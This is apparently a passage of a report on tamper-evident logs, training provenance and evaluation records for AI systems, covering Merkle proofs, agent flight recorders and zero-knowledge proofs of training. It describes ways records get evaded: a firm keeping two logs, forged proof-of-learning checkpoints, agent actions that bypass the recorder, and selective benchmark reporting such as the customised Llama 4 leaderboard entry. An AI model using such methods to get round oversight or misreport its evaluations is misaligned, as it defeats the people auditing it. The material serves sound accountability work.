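An auditor who checks a log regularly also wants to know that the new version still contains everything in the old one. Suppose the auditor received a head on 6 March when the log had six entries, and receives another in September when it has eight. The old root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The firm sends the auditor H1234, H56 and H78, and the auditor makes two calculations:

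- H1234 and H56 together must give the old root.
- H56 and H78 give H5678, and H1234 and H5678 together must give the new root.

This is a consistency proof. If the administrator changed entry 3 in June, the September root depends on a new value of H1234. The old value works only in the first calculation and the new value only in the second, so the auditor knows that somebody has changed the early part of the log, but not which entry. An old copy of the entries would show which one.

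#### How the proofs grow

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 hashes, which is about 960 bytes with 32-byte SHA-256 hashes. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, a proof for one of 80 million events took about 3 kilobytes, partly because it also included a path to the newest entry. The prototype could add 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing.

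The largest use of these trees is for web certificates, the files that let a browser check that it has reached, say, a bank's real site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how the companies that issue certificates can enter them in public logs. The bank can then watch the logs for certificates it never asked for. The document also has the software add one marker before hashing an entry and a different one before hashing a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

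#### Proving that a search left nothing out

A tree can also help with filtered exports, like the one Mensah made for the lawsuit. In Crosby and Wallach's design, each point in the tree can carry a summary of everything beneath it, such as the earliest and latest times, and the hash covers that summary. If the client asks for all entries from 6 March, the firm sends those entries and the summaries of the branches it left out. The client can then check that none of those branches contains an entry from that day.

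The firm has to choose the summaries when it starts the log. A search by model version would still miss entries relabelled 2.4.1b, but a search by time would find them. The method also works only if the software recorded the right time or label.

### Why the log head has to leave the firm

If a firm holds every copy of its log heads, it can later rebuild the tree and sign a new root, just as it could rebuild a chain. The proofs expose the change only to someone who holds an old head that the firm can't replace.

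Even then, the firm can keep two logs. It could show the client one in which Alvarez confirmed the email and its insurer one in which nobody did. Each log would have a valid head and pass its own checks. Laurie and colleagues concede that keeping two logs in this way can defeat their audits, and they leave the remedy to other work. Crosby and Wallach suggest that clients and auditors exchange the heads they receive, or that the keeper publish each head where everybody sees the same one. If the client and the insurer compared heads for the same number of entries, they would discover the second log.

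Descriptions of newer systems can make this problem sound solved when it isn't. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that two different logs can't have the same final hash, a property it calls "non-equivocation". Despite what the name might suggest, a firm can still tell two people different things by keeping two logs and giving each person a different hash.

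#### Three places to send it

One option is a trusted timestamp. Under the standard in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), the firm sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the result and returns it. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better.

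A timestamp from March would expose an edit made in June, but the firm holds the timestamp and decides whether to show it. The firm could timestamp two versions of the log on the same evening and later produce whichever one suits it. It could also delete every entry after 450 and hide the deletion by showing the timestamp for entry 450 and withholding the one for entry 500.

An outside witness, such as an audit firm, can keep its own copies of the log's heads and require a consistency proof before accepting each new one. This exposes both rewritten entries and entries deleted from the end of the log, as long as the witness is honest and everyone who relies on the log uses the same witness, or witnesses who compare the heads they hold.

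The firm can also write its heads to a public ledger such as Ethereum's blockchain, which computers around the world maintain together. Anyone can read the heads there, even after the firm has closed.

| Where the log head goes | What this adds | What the firm could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The firm signs and keeps it | Links the log to the firm's key | Rewrite the log and sign again |
| Timestamping authority | The log existed by that time | Timestamp two logs, or hide the latest timestamp |
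| Outside witness | Each new log contains the old one | Show another log to people who don't use the witness |
| Public ledger | Anyone can compare heads, without asking the firm or a witness | Post late, or post a second log from an undeclared account |

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, prefer the public ledger for disputes between organisations because, they argue, it is the only option that doesn't require the two sides to agree beforehand on someone to trust. They think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an organisation's internal audits. They accept that a timestamp or a witness's log may be cheaper and simpler for two parties with an agreed auditor.

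The argument for using a ledger instead of a timestamping authority is weaker in court, because a judge can decide afterwards whether the authority deserves trust. In the EU, qualified timestamps are legally presumed accurate even if the opposing party never agreed to the provider. A ledger is more useful for exposing a second log kept by the same firm, but only if everyone knows in advance which account the firm posts from. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each recorder announces its account, and a second, conflicting entry for the same period counts as evidence of misconduct.

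#### How often to send it

The entries written since the last outside copy are exposed, because the firm can still change or delete them and then send a head for the altered version. Sending heads more often shortens that period but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the fees for 100,000 events at one event per second:

| Events between postings | Exposed period | Fees on Ethereum itself | Fees on a cheaper secondary network |
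|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The fee estimates are based on the amount of computation measured on a test network and on assumed prices, so the real fees will vary. Even if fees were ten times higher, most firms could afford the secondary network. The firm could still deliberately post late. A fixed schedule would make a late posting visible, but someone has to check for it.

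Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in the 1990s that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine doesn't need their changing keys, because it can send each entry there as soon as it's made. Few machines had such a connection then, but a commercial AI service usually does. If the entries are too sensitive to share, the firm can send their hashes instead.

### What recent AI logging systems cost

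#### Waiting for the disk

Computers usually hold new data in memory for a moment before they write it to a disk. If an AI system answers a user and then loses power during that moment, the record of the answer is lost. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a program built around this problem. It checks each request to an AI system against a policy, logs the decision and returns a signed receipt, which states whether the record was safely on disk when the program signed the receipt.

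In tests on one Apple computer, with four requests at a time, waiting for the disk raised the typical delay from 0.14 milliseconds to 16 milliseconds and cut throughput from about 27,000 requests per second to about 242. Adding more workers didn't help, because the system writes one record at a time to keep the records in order.

A user who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice an extra 16 milliseconds. The limit of 242 requests per second is more serious for a large service, which would have to run many such logs in parallel, each with its own numbering. The firm could also wait only for the most important records, such as those of emails and payments, and note on the other receipts that the record was not yet safe.

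In an earlier paper, Beshane described a previous version of RuntimeGuard-AI and reported performance figures that its released code did not reproduce. Beshane discloses this in the new paper, whose tests measure each setting separately.

#### A recorder for agents

Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, a Merkle tree for every 100 events and a posting to a public ledger. Each record has eight parts:

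- the action the model proposed
- the rules that checked it
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the documents and other inputs the agent used
- the versions of the software
- any other agent that asked for the action.

It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

The designers encrypt the contents of each record separately and put only hashes in the chain. A firm can therefore give an auditor the keys to three records out of a thousand without revealing the others. Keeping the contents outside the chain also makes it easier to delete personal data later.

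The full system took about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for a plain log, and stored 512 bytes per event instead of 272. Nearly all of the test data was artificial, but the designers also replayed 38 events from real runs of a coding agent and found the same pattern of relative overhead.

Bindschaedler and colleagues then altered a log of 10,000 events at ten different places. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those to the last event, because no later entry depended on it. Adding the trees made those changes detectable too. Only the full system, with its public postings, detected a second version of the log.

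The result for the last event is probably too favourable, because 10,000 events divide evenly into trees of 100, so the last event completed a tree. In a running system, up to 99 recent events may be waiting for their tree to be completed, and an intruder could remove them from the end of the log unless another machine had a copy.

#### Records of a fixed size

Kao starts from a different worry, that even an encrypted log can reveal information through the length of its entries. In a hospital, an unusually long record might mean the patient had a scan. Kao's system turns every event into the same number of hashes, typically 8 to 12, and signs them together. The hashes cover items such as the inputs, outputs and model version. Making one record took 28 microseconds.

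An auditor needs the original event to check a record, since nobody can recover the event from the hashes. If the firm loses the event, the record proves only that something happened. As Beshane notes, hashing also doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess. If a field can only be "approved" or "denied", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The usual solution is to add a random number to the value before hashing it.

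| System | Protection | Typical time per record | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | Hash chain | 0.02 ms | The keeper can rebuild the chain |
| Fixed-size records | Hashes with a signature, in a chain or tree | 0.03 ms | Needs an outside copy of the chain or tree, and the original events |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Chain, trees and public ledger | 0.05 ms | Events that bypass the recorder |
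| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 | Signed receipts and linked trees | 0.14 ms, or 16 ms with a confirmed write to disk | Second logs, and a return to an older copy of the whole log |

The times come from different computers and different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the designs by speed. The first three are also far too short to include a confirmed write to disk like the one Beshane measured. But all of them are much shorter than the time a language model takes to answer, so speed is not a good reason for an AI company to keep a plain log.

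### False and missing entries

Like the hash chain that Dai and colleagues tested, all these designs can show that nobody changed an entry after the firm committed to it. They can't show that the entry was true or that the software logged every event.

The designers mostly accept this limit. Nakrani assumes that the software records events honestly, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly rule out completeness as a goal. Schneier and Kelsey warn that an intruder can keep writing plausible entries, and could stage a fake break-in hours after the real one to mislead investigators about when it happened. An outsider who wants more assurance needs evidence from outside the log, or a system in which skipping the log has consequences.

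#### Sequence numbers

RuntimeGuard-AI V2 numbers its records and, when it restarts, will not open a log with a number missing. If it fails to write a record, it stops rather than leave a gap. These checks detect the loss of records that the program has already numbered, but not events that never reached it.

Numbers are more useful when another machine issues them. Suppose the mail gateway numbered each email from the agent's account and the agent's log had to include that number. In the example where the gateway recorded four emails and the agent's log only three, the log might show numbers 1, 2 and 4. A reader could then tell from the log alone that an email was missing. If the missing email was the last one, though, the numbers would show no gap.

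#### Receipts

A signed receipt lets a user challenge the log. Anyone who holds one of Beshane's receipts can demand the matching record and proof that it is in the tree. These receipts cover policy decisions, but a chatbot provider could issue similar ones for its answers. A user would then have a statement signed by the company instead of only a screenshot. If the company later produced a log without that conversation, the receipt would be strong evidence that the log was incomplete.

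The user has to keep the receipt, and the company has to issue it before anyone knows there will be a dispute. Ordinary users won't manage receipts by hand, so the app would have to store them automatically, preferably somewhere the company can't delete them.

#### No log entry, no action

Laurie and colleagues want browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that doesn't appear in a public log. A company that issues certificates would then have to log them all, because an unlogged certificate would be useless to customers. The firm could apply the same rule to its agent by having the mail gateway send an email only if it came with a receipt from an outside log.

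This is probably the best protection against missing entries, but it covers only actions that must pass through such a checkpoint. An agent that can also post files to a website could bypass the checkpoint that way. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the checkpoint in a protected part of a processor, which can sign a statement identifying the software it is running. An outsider could then check that the firm had not swapped in a program that skips the log. They have not built this, and somebody who stole the processor's signing key could still fake the statement.

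#### Independent recorders and counterpart logs

A second recorder that someone else controls, like the traffic ledger Dai and colleagues used, can expose both false and missing entries in the log if it is placed where the traffic passes.

Another organisation often already has a record of the same event, as the press office that received the client's file does. Schneier and Kelsey describe how to link such logs. One machine sends the latest hash of its chain to the other, which enters it in its own log and then sends back its own latest hash for the first machine to enter. After that, neither keeper can rewrite its earlier entries without contradicting the other's log. Agent Flight Recorder uses a similar link. When one agent gives a task to another, the second agent's record includes the hash of the request in the first agent's log.

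If the same firm owns both machines, it can rewrite both logs. When two logs disagree, the hashes don't show which one is right.

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approver sign the specific action with a personal key, so that the log holds a signature instead of a name. The logging software could not fake Alvarez's approval without her key. The signature would not show, however, that she had opened the file before approving the action.

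Some entries have no counterpart outside the firm. When the firm's classifier gives an attachment a risk score of 0.08, the calculation happens only on the firm's own servers. A copy of the hash held outside the firm can prove that the log has contained 0.08 since March, but to find out whether the classifier produced that score, an investigator would have to run the same version on the same file.

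## Records of how a model was trained

If an investigator reruns the firm's classifier on the client's file and gets 0.08 again, the log recorded the score correctly, but nobody knows yet why it was so low. The training data may have contained nothing like that file, or someone may have mislabelled similar files. To find out, the investigator needs records of how the firm made that version of the classifier.

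### What a training record has to tie together

- Data snapshots are frozen copies of the data at each stage. A live database won't do, because its contents keep changing.
- Filtering code is the exact program that removed duplicates, private details or unwanted documents.
- The configuration includes the base model, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the random seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices.
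- Checkpoints are copies of the weights that the software saves during training.
- Staff approvals show who allowed the data, the run and the release.
- The final weights are the model itself.

A company can keep records of its training data and training runs and still be unable to show how a particular model was trained. Suppose it has three data snapshots and four training runs from the same month. Unless each record contains the hashes of the things it depended on, nobody can say which snapshot produced version 6 of the classifier.

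### One fine-tuning run, signed step by step

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Suppose the firm made version 6 in January by fine-tuning a model it had downloaded.

1. A data engineer, Haddad, exports 60,000 documents, each labelled confidential or not. She signs the hash of this snapshot, which begins 9c1e.
2. A filtering program removes 7,700 duplicates and damaged files. Its signed record names the version of the code, the hash of the data that went in (9c1e) and the hash of the 52,300 documents that came out (b7a4).
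3. The firm's lawyer, Sato, checks the licences and client contracts, then signs an approval for b7a4.
4. The training cluster loads the data, the base model and the settings, saves five checkpoints and writes the final weights (3da2). It signs the record below.
5. After testing, a manager signs a release statement that names 3da2 as version 6.

```
output:     classifier weights    3da2...
inputs:     filtered documents    b7a4...
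            base model            11fd...
            training code         5f20...
            configuration         e08b...
saved:      5 checkpoints         (one hash each)
machine:    training-cluster-2
finished:   2026-01-14T22:10:31Z
```

An auditor can follow the chain backwards. She hashes the weights on the live server, finds 3da2 in the release statement and the training record, and follows b7a4 to Sato's approval and the filter. If Haddad had added 400 client contracts after the approval, the hash in the training record would not match the one in Sato's signed approval. As with a log, an outsider should hold each record's hash from January.

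Step 4 is the weak link. The training record lists the files that the software logged as read. If the training script also downloaded another file halfway through the run, the record might not show it.

### Signatures, attestations and bills of materials

Model signing protects the end of this chain. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the list, so anyone who downloads the model can detect a damaged or substituted file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The tool can link a signature to an account, such as an email address, and record it in a public log. But a developer can also sign a model trained on stolen or sabotaged data.

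An attestation is a signed, checkable statement about which software, model or data someone used in a step. Software developers already use a framework called in-toto to link such statements. The owner of a project signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A checker confirms that the right people signed and that each step used the previous step's output. This would expose a training run on data that had skipped a required filtering step, provided the signers reported their inputs honestly.

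SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how hard it is to forge the statement about a build, which here would be the training run. At build level 1, the statement exists. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At level 3, the service also prevents the build's scripts from accessing the signing key and keeps builds from interfering with one another. At that level, Haddad could not forge the statement by editing her training script, but whoever runs the service could still forge it. Level 3 also doesn't guarantee a complete list of inputs, so the extra download could still go unrecorded.

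An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a model's components, such as its base model, data sets, software libraries and licences. Two common formats for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for models and data sets in 2023 and 2024. If someone discovers illegal images in a popular data set, a company with good inventories can quickly find which of its models used it. The inventory is still only the maker's declaration, and an auditor cannot check an entry that reads "customer documents, 2025" and has no hash.

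### Replaying parts of the training

An outsider can check the training run itself by repeating part of it. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2021, which they called proof-of-learning. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains, the trainer keeps a series of checkpoints and records the data used to reach each one, along with other details needed to continue the run. For example, the verifier loads checkpoint 40, trains it on the data listed for checkpoint 41, and compares the result with the trainer's checkpoint 41. If the two differ too much, the verifier rejects the proof.

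Graphics chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next, so the verifier has to accept small differences. Checking every interval would mean repeating the entire training, so Jia and colleagues had the verifier check only the largest changes in the weights.

They designed the method to settle who owned a model, and argued that a thief would have to do as much work to fake a training history as to train the model. Rui Zhang and colleagues soon disproved this. In 2022, they made up checkpoints that led to the stolen weights, then altered the training examples slightly so that each step, when repeated, landed close enough to the next checkpoint to pass the check.

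In 2023, Congyu Fang and colleagues, including Jia, found attacks that need less computation. One exploits the verifier's margin of error. Suppose the stolen weights lie a distance of 10 from a random starting point, and the verifier accepts errors of up to 0.01. The thief places 2,000 fake checkpoints along a straight line between the two, each 0.005 from the next, and declares a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats a step, the weights hardly move and end up about 0.005 from the next checkpoint, so every step passes even though no training took place. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how deep learning works.

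Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a goal closer to what a court needs. Their proof-of-training-data has to convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. They added two defences:

- The trainer commits to the random seed before training. If the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, the trainer can't later choose values that make a false history work.
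- The verifier tests whether the model briefly overfits. A model usually predicts data better just after training on it. If the trainer says the software used certain documents between checkpoints 40 and 41, predictions for those documents should improve noticeably at 41.

These checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning research. The overfitting test is better at exposing documents the trainer falsely lists than at finding ones the trainer leaves out. If the trainer adds ten unlisted documents to a set of millions, the listed documents will still look normal, and the effect on the weights may be smaller than the rounding differences.

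*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the method also doesn't work when the trainer can't know all the data in advance. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts, so it creates much of its data during training. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning for models that write code and solve math problems.

Replaying training also takes a lot of storage. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the optimiser's running averages can add another 560. A thousand such checkpoints would fill about 700 terabytes. The trainer may also refuse to show the checkpoints to an outsider. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that the trainer first give the verifier only hashes of the weights and data. A computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection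 or permanent storage, would then run the check and report only the result.

In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh dealt with the rounding problem by recording rounding decisions during training, so that an auditor with a different graphics chip could reproduce the weights exactly. This removes the margin of error that the thief exploited, but their largest model had only 117 million weights and the auditor still has to repeat the training.

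### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. It has three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of success.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

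Cryptographers define the last property with an imaginary program called a simulator, and *VeriLoRA* (2025), which describes a proof for fine-tuning, uses this definition. The simulator has no access to the secret weights or training data, yet it produces messages that no efficient test can distinguish from the real proof. Since the simulator can do this without the secrets, the real proof can't reveal them.

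For the firm's classifier, the statement might be "I ran this training program on the data with hash b7a4 and got the weights with hash 3da2." The prover's software turns every calculation in the run into equations and proves that they all hold. Neither the auditor nor the client sees a document or a weight. Unlike a signature from the training cluster, the proof doesn't depend on the firm's honesty about the calculation.

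Proving how a model was trained takes an enormous amount of computation, because each training step adds its own calculations. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report that Kaizen, a system from 2024, took almost 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. At that rate, a short run of 1,000 steps would take about ten days to prove. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical, with current techniques, to simply prove every step for a large language model.

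Newer systems reduce the work in one of two ways. The first is to prove a kind of training that takes less computation. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, cover LoRA, which leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights. They report 17 to 31 seconds per step on 2,048 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), so 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. Their system also ties the proof to a list of data sources, licences and filters.

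Those speeds are surprisingly fast. Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds to cover most of a single forward pass, in which the model only makes predictions, on 512 tokens with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. A training step requires more computation, so the two sets of figures are hard to reconcile unless Akgül and colleagues used a much smaller model or much faster hardware.

The second way is to prove less. Despite its name, zkLLMPoT proves only that a model achieves a stated score, not how it was trained. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test documents, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them. The trainer then proves that the committed weights achieve the score. A hospital could use this to check a supplier's claim to have specialised a model in medical text, since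 such training typically improves its predictions there. However, the proof wouldn't show which data the supplier had used, and any data could have produced the score.

| System | Model | Number of weights | What it proves | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT (2023) | Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 1,000 | Training | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation |
| ZKAudit (2024) | Image recognition | 3.5 million | One training step | 5.5 minutes |
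| Kaizen (2024) | Image recognition | 10.1 million | One training step | 15 minutes |
| Confidential-DPproof (2024) | Logistic regression | 41,000 | Training with a privacy guarantee | 100 hours |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | A score, not the training | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Language model | 13 billion | A score, not the training | 131 seconds |

The zkLLMPoT times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete proof for a real model would take longer. Preparing the weights took another 2 to 3.5 minutes for the smaller models, though the trainer has to do that only once per model. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

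Even a perfect proof of training would verify only the calculation. If Haddad labelled a confidential contract as public, the proof would still be valid, although the classifier had learned from the wrong label.

### Proving that something was not in the training data

To prove that a model never learned from a document, a developer has to show that the document is not in a given data set and that the model learned from nothing else. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed this as an unsolved problem in 2024. Showing that the model learned from nothing else is still very hard for large models because it requires a full proof of the training.

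The first half, showing that a document is missing from the data, is easy for exact copies. The developer hashes every document, sorts the hashes and builds a Merkle tree over the sorted list. To show that a document is missing, it reveals the two neighbouring hashes that the document's hash would fall between. An outsider can check this without seeing the rest of the data. But an extra comma changes the hash completely, so the proof doesn't rule out near-copies. A search for shared phrases would find those, though it could miss a translation, a summary, or practice problems that another model generated from the document.

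Dates can make it unnecessary to search a data set for a document. If an outsider has held the data set's hash since 1 June, the data set can't contain a document written in July. It can't contain a paraphrase or summary of that document either, because the document didn't exist yet. The developer still has to show that it added no newer data.

Outsiders can also run a membership inference test on the finished model, checking for signs, such as unusually confident predictions, that it was trained on a particular text. But a model may predict a news article well because it was trained on other texts that quote the article, or because the article is predictable. To measure how often the test gives a false alarm, a tester would need a similar model trained without the article. Akgül and colleagues cite research concluding that such tests can't reliably confirm or rule out the use of a specific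 record.

A planted marker gives better evidence. Before a user puts a draft into a chatbot, she picks one of 1,000 random strings and adds it to the text. If a later model wasn't trained on that string, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that it will give the string a higher probability than any of the other 999. A negative result proves little, because the developer's filters may have removed the string and kept the rest of the draft.

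#### The New York Times and OpenAI's training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for using its articles to train ChatGPT without permission, and other publishers followed. On 9 July 2026 the Times and 16 other media organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence, according to *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026), a Times article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

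In their sanctions motion, the publishers say that OpenAI claimed for two years that it could not search its training data and output logs for their work. They rely on the second deposition of an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, who they say "admitted" something about such searches, but the details are redacted in the public version. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) reproduces the passage and the judge's order that the two sides propose a timetable for further arguments.

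OpenAI has said it limits the sharing of ChatGPT logs to protect users' privacy, according to the Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. Privacy is a serious reason to limit access to private chats, but a weak one for refusing to search a training set for published news articles.

The publishers can't easily tell what OpenAI can search, because only OpenAI's staff know the systems. A training record should therefore describe the available searches and how well they work. A neutral examiner could test a search with 100 articles already known to be in the data. If the search found 98 of them, a failure to find another article would be fairly good evidence that the article wasn't there, but if it found only 40, the failure would be weak evidence.

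#### Buckmaster's prompts

OpenAI was the party claiming absence in the Navier–Stokes dispute. Its denial, as reported by Smithsonian Magazine, covers two months of prompts that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster gave Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster and Alpöge reached their main result on the related Euler equations on 15 August, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, so the denial covers the most valuable drafts. It doesn't cover Buckmaster's earlier drafts or anything Alpöge typed.

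Their work could have reached OpenAI's system by several routes, and each would have left different records.

| Possible route | Records that could confirm or exclude it |
|---|---|
| Codex sessions went straight into the training data | Account settings, and a dated log of every transfer of user data to training |
| A de-identified or rewritten version went in | The de-identification code, with its inputs and outputs |
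| The model inherited it from an older model, or from one that wrote or graded its training examples | The data lists for all of those models |
| The agents found it while they worked | Logs of their tool calls, and the saved copy of the internet they searched |
| Staff heard about it and steered the agents | All prompts and internal messages from 1 to 5 September |

Each of OpenAI's other denials covers only some of these routes. The Next Web reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem. Even if that is true, the training data remains a possible route. OpenAI also offered to show the pair all of its prompts, which would help with the last row.

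Account settings show only what OpenAI was allowed to do, so an investigator would also need the transfer log to see whether the software followed them. Codex users with personal accounts have to opt out if they don't want OpenAI to train on their content, whereas OpenAI excludes business accounts by default, according to Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*. Live Science could not establish which kind of account Buckmaster had.

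If de-identification removes every link between a text and the user's account, OpenAI can't use the account to check whether Buckmaster's drafts are in the training data. This might explain why OpenAI first said that it could not rule this out. The examiner would have to get the drafts from Buckmaster and search the data for their unusual formulas and phrases. A separate, locked table linking each text to its source would make the search easier but weaken the privacy protection.

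A cutoff date could support OpenAI's later statement without any search. If the system's newest user data dated from before 9 July, it could not include any of Buckmaster's prompts from the next two months. OpenAI would need a hash of that data that an outsider had held since then, and evidence that no newer user data was added. It had been training the model only since 28 August, and it switched its agents to a further-trained version during the project. The examiner would therefore have to identify every version the agents used and check each one's training data.

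Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. Finding the drafts in the training data would disprove a claim that they were absent, but it would not show that they had helped. Scientific American reported that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed the approach the AI used, so the model could have learned it from their work. To measure the drafts' influence, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them and repeat the project. OpenAI estimates that a customer would have paid about $15 million for an effort like the first one, excluding training. The agents might also succeed or fail by chance, so a single repeat would be weak evidence.

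## Records of evaluations and audits

Outsiders usually learn about an AI model's evaluation from a single sentence. Suppose a developer wants to sell a medical chatbot to a hospital and states that "model M scored 85% on test T", where T is a set of 500 medical questions. Nobody from the hospital watched the test, so the hospital would need a record of nine things to rely on that claim.

| What to record | The dispute it would settle |
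|---|---|
| Hash of the exact weights, and any filters around the model | Is this the model the hospital is buying? |
| Version and hash of the test | Did the developer drop or reword hard questions? |
| Full prompts and tools | Did M see worked examples, or look up the answers online? |
| Sampling settings, such as how randomly M picks its words and how many attempts it gets | Did M answer once, or did the best of ten attempts count? |
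| Every run, including discarded ones | Did the developer publish only the best result? |
| Raw transcripts | Did M really give the answers behind the score? |
| The grader, whether a program, a model or a person with instructions | Would another grader have marked the same answers right? |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Did the developer leave out questions that M failed? |
| Staff who wrote, ran, graded and approved the test | Who could have influenced the score, and whom can a lawyer question? |

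These details can change a score a lot. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on 500 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. It got 51.4% right, or 57.4% when they left out answers that the grading program couldn't read. The uncompressed model scored 58.9%, which the researchers compare with a published score of 66.7% from prompts that included five worked examples. Someone could truthfully quote any of these four figures as Llama's score.

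The grader also affects the score. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, a grader that accepts all the correct answers and a quarter of the wrong ones will give it a score of 85%.

Discarded runs are the easiest records to hide. Suppose model M averages 82% on a 500-question test, with a standard deviation of two points between runs. A developer who runs the test ten times and publishes the best run can expect to report about 85%, and all the transcripts will be genuine and all the hashes valid. Medicine had a similar problem with unpublished drug trials, and since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that the sponsors did not register in advance. An AI developer could likewise number each run and send the number to an outsider before starting. The outsider could then detect a missing numbered run, but not a run the developer never numbered, because 500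 questions take too little computing to show up on a bill.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard

In April 2025 a dispute arose over the first item in the table, the exact weights. Meta had just released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone can download, and a version of it ranked near the top of LMArena. LMArena rates models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Users questioned the result, and LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

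The published comparisons showed that the tested version gave longer answers than the downloadable one, with more formatting and many emoticons, The Decoder reported. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that when LMArena ranked the downloadable version, it came below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The article quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place.

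Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch text, which Willison also quotes, credited the rating of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The rating was probably accurate for the model that people had voted on, but the model they could download was a different one.

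If Meta had published the hash of the tested weights, anyone who downloaded the released weights could have discovered in minutes that they were different. That wouldn't work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer could publish one hash and run a different model.

### Running a test on trusted hardware

Special hardware can make that substitution much harder. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated and encrypted part of a computer, designed so that even the computer's owner can't see inside. In remote attestation, the chip hashes the software in the enclave and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. Someone elsewhere can then check what is running. Schnabl and colleagues use this to test a secret model with secret questions:

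1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the grading program.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates a pair of keys. The chip signs a statement linking the public key to that software.
3. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave hashes both, runs the test and produces one overall score.
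5. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the grading program. The enclave publishes it in a public log.

The test questions stay hidden from the developer, as do the model's weights from the auditor. The same hardware can later run the model for customers. It loads only weights whose hash matches the tested model's, and with each answer it provides a signed statement linking that answer to the tested model. A customer could then tell whether a score belonged to the model they were using.

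#### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud, using 500 prompts from each of three tests. The enclave could not use a graphics chip, so they ran a compressed Llama 3.1 on an ordinary processor.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
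| Graphics chip, full model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

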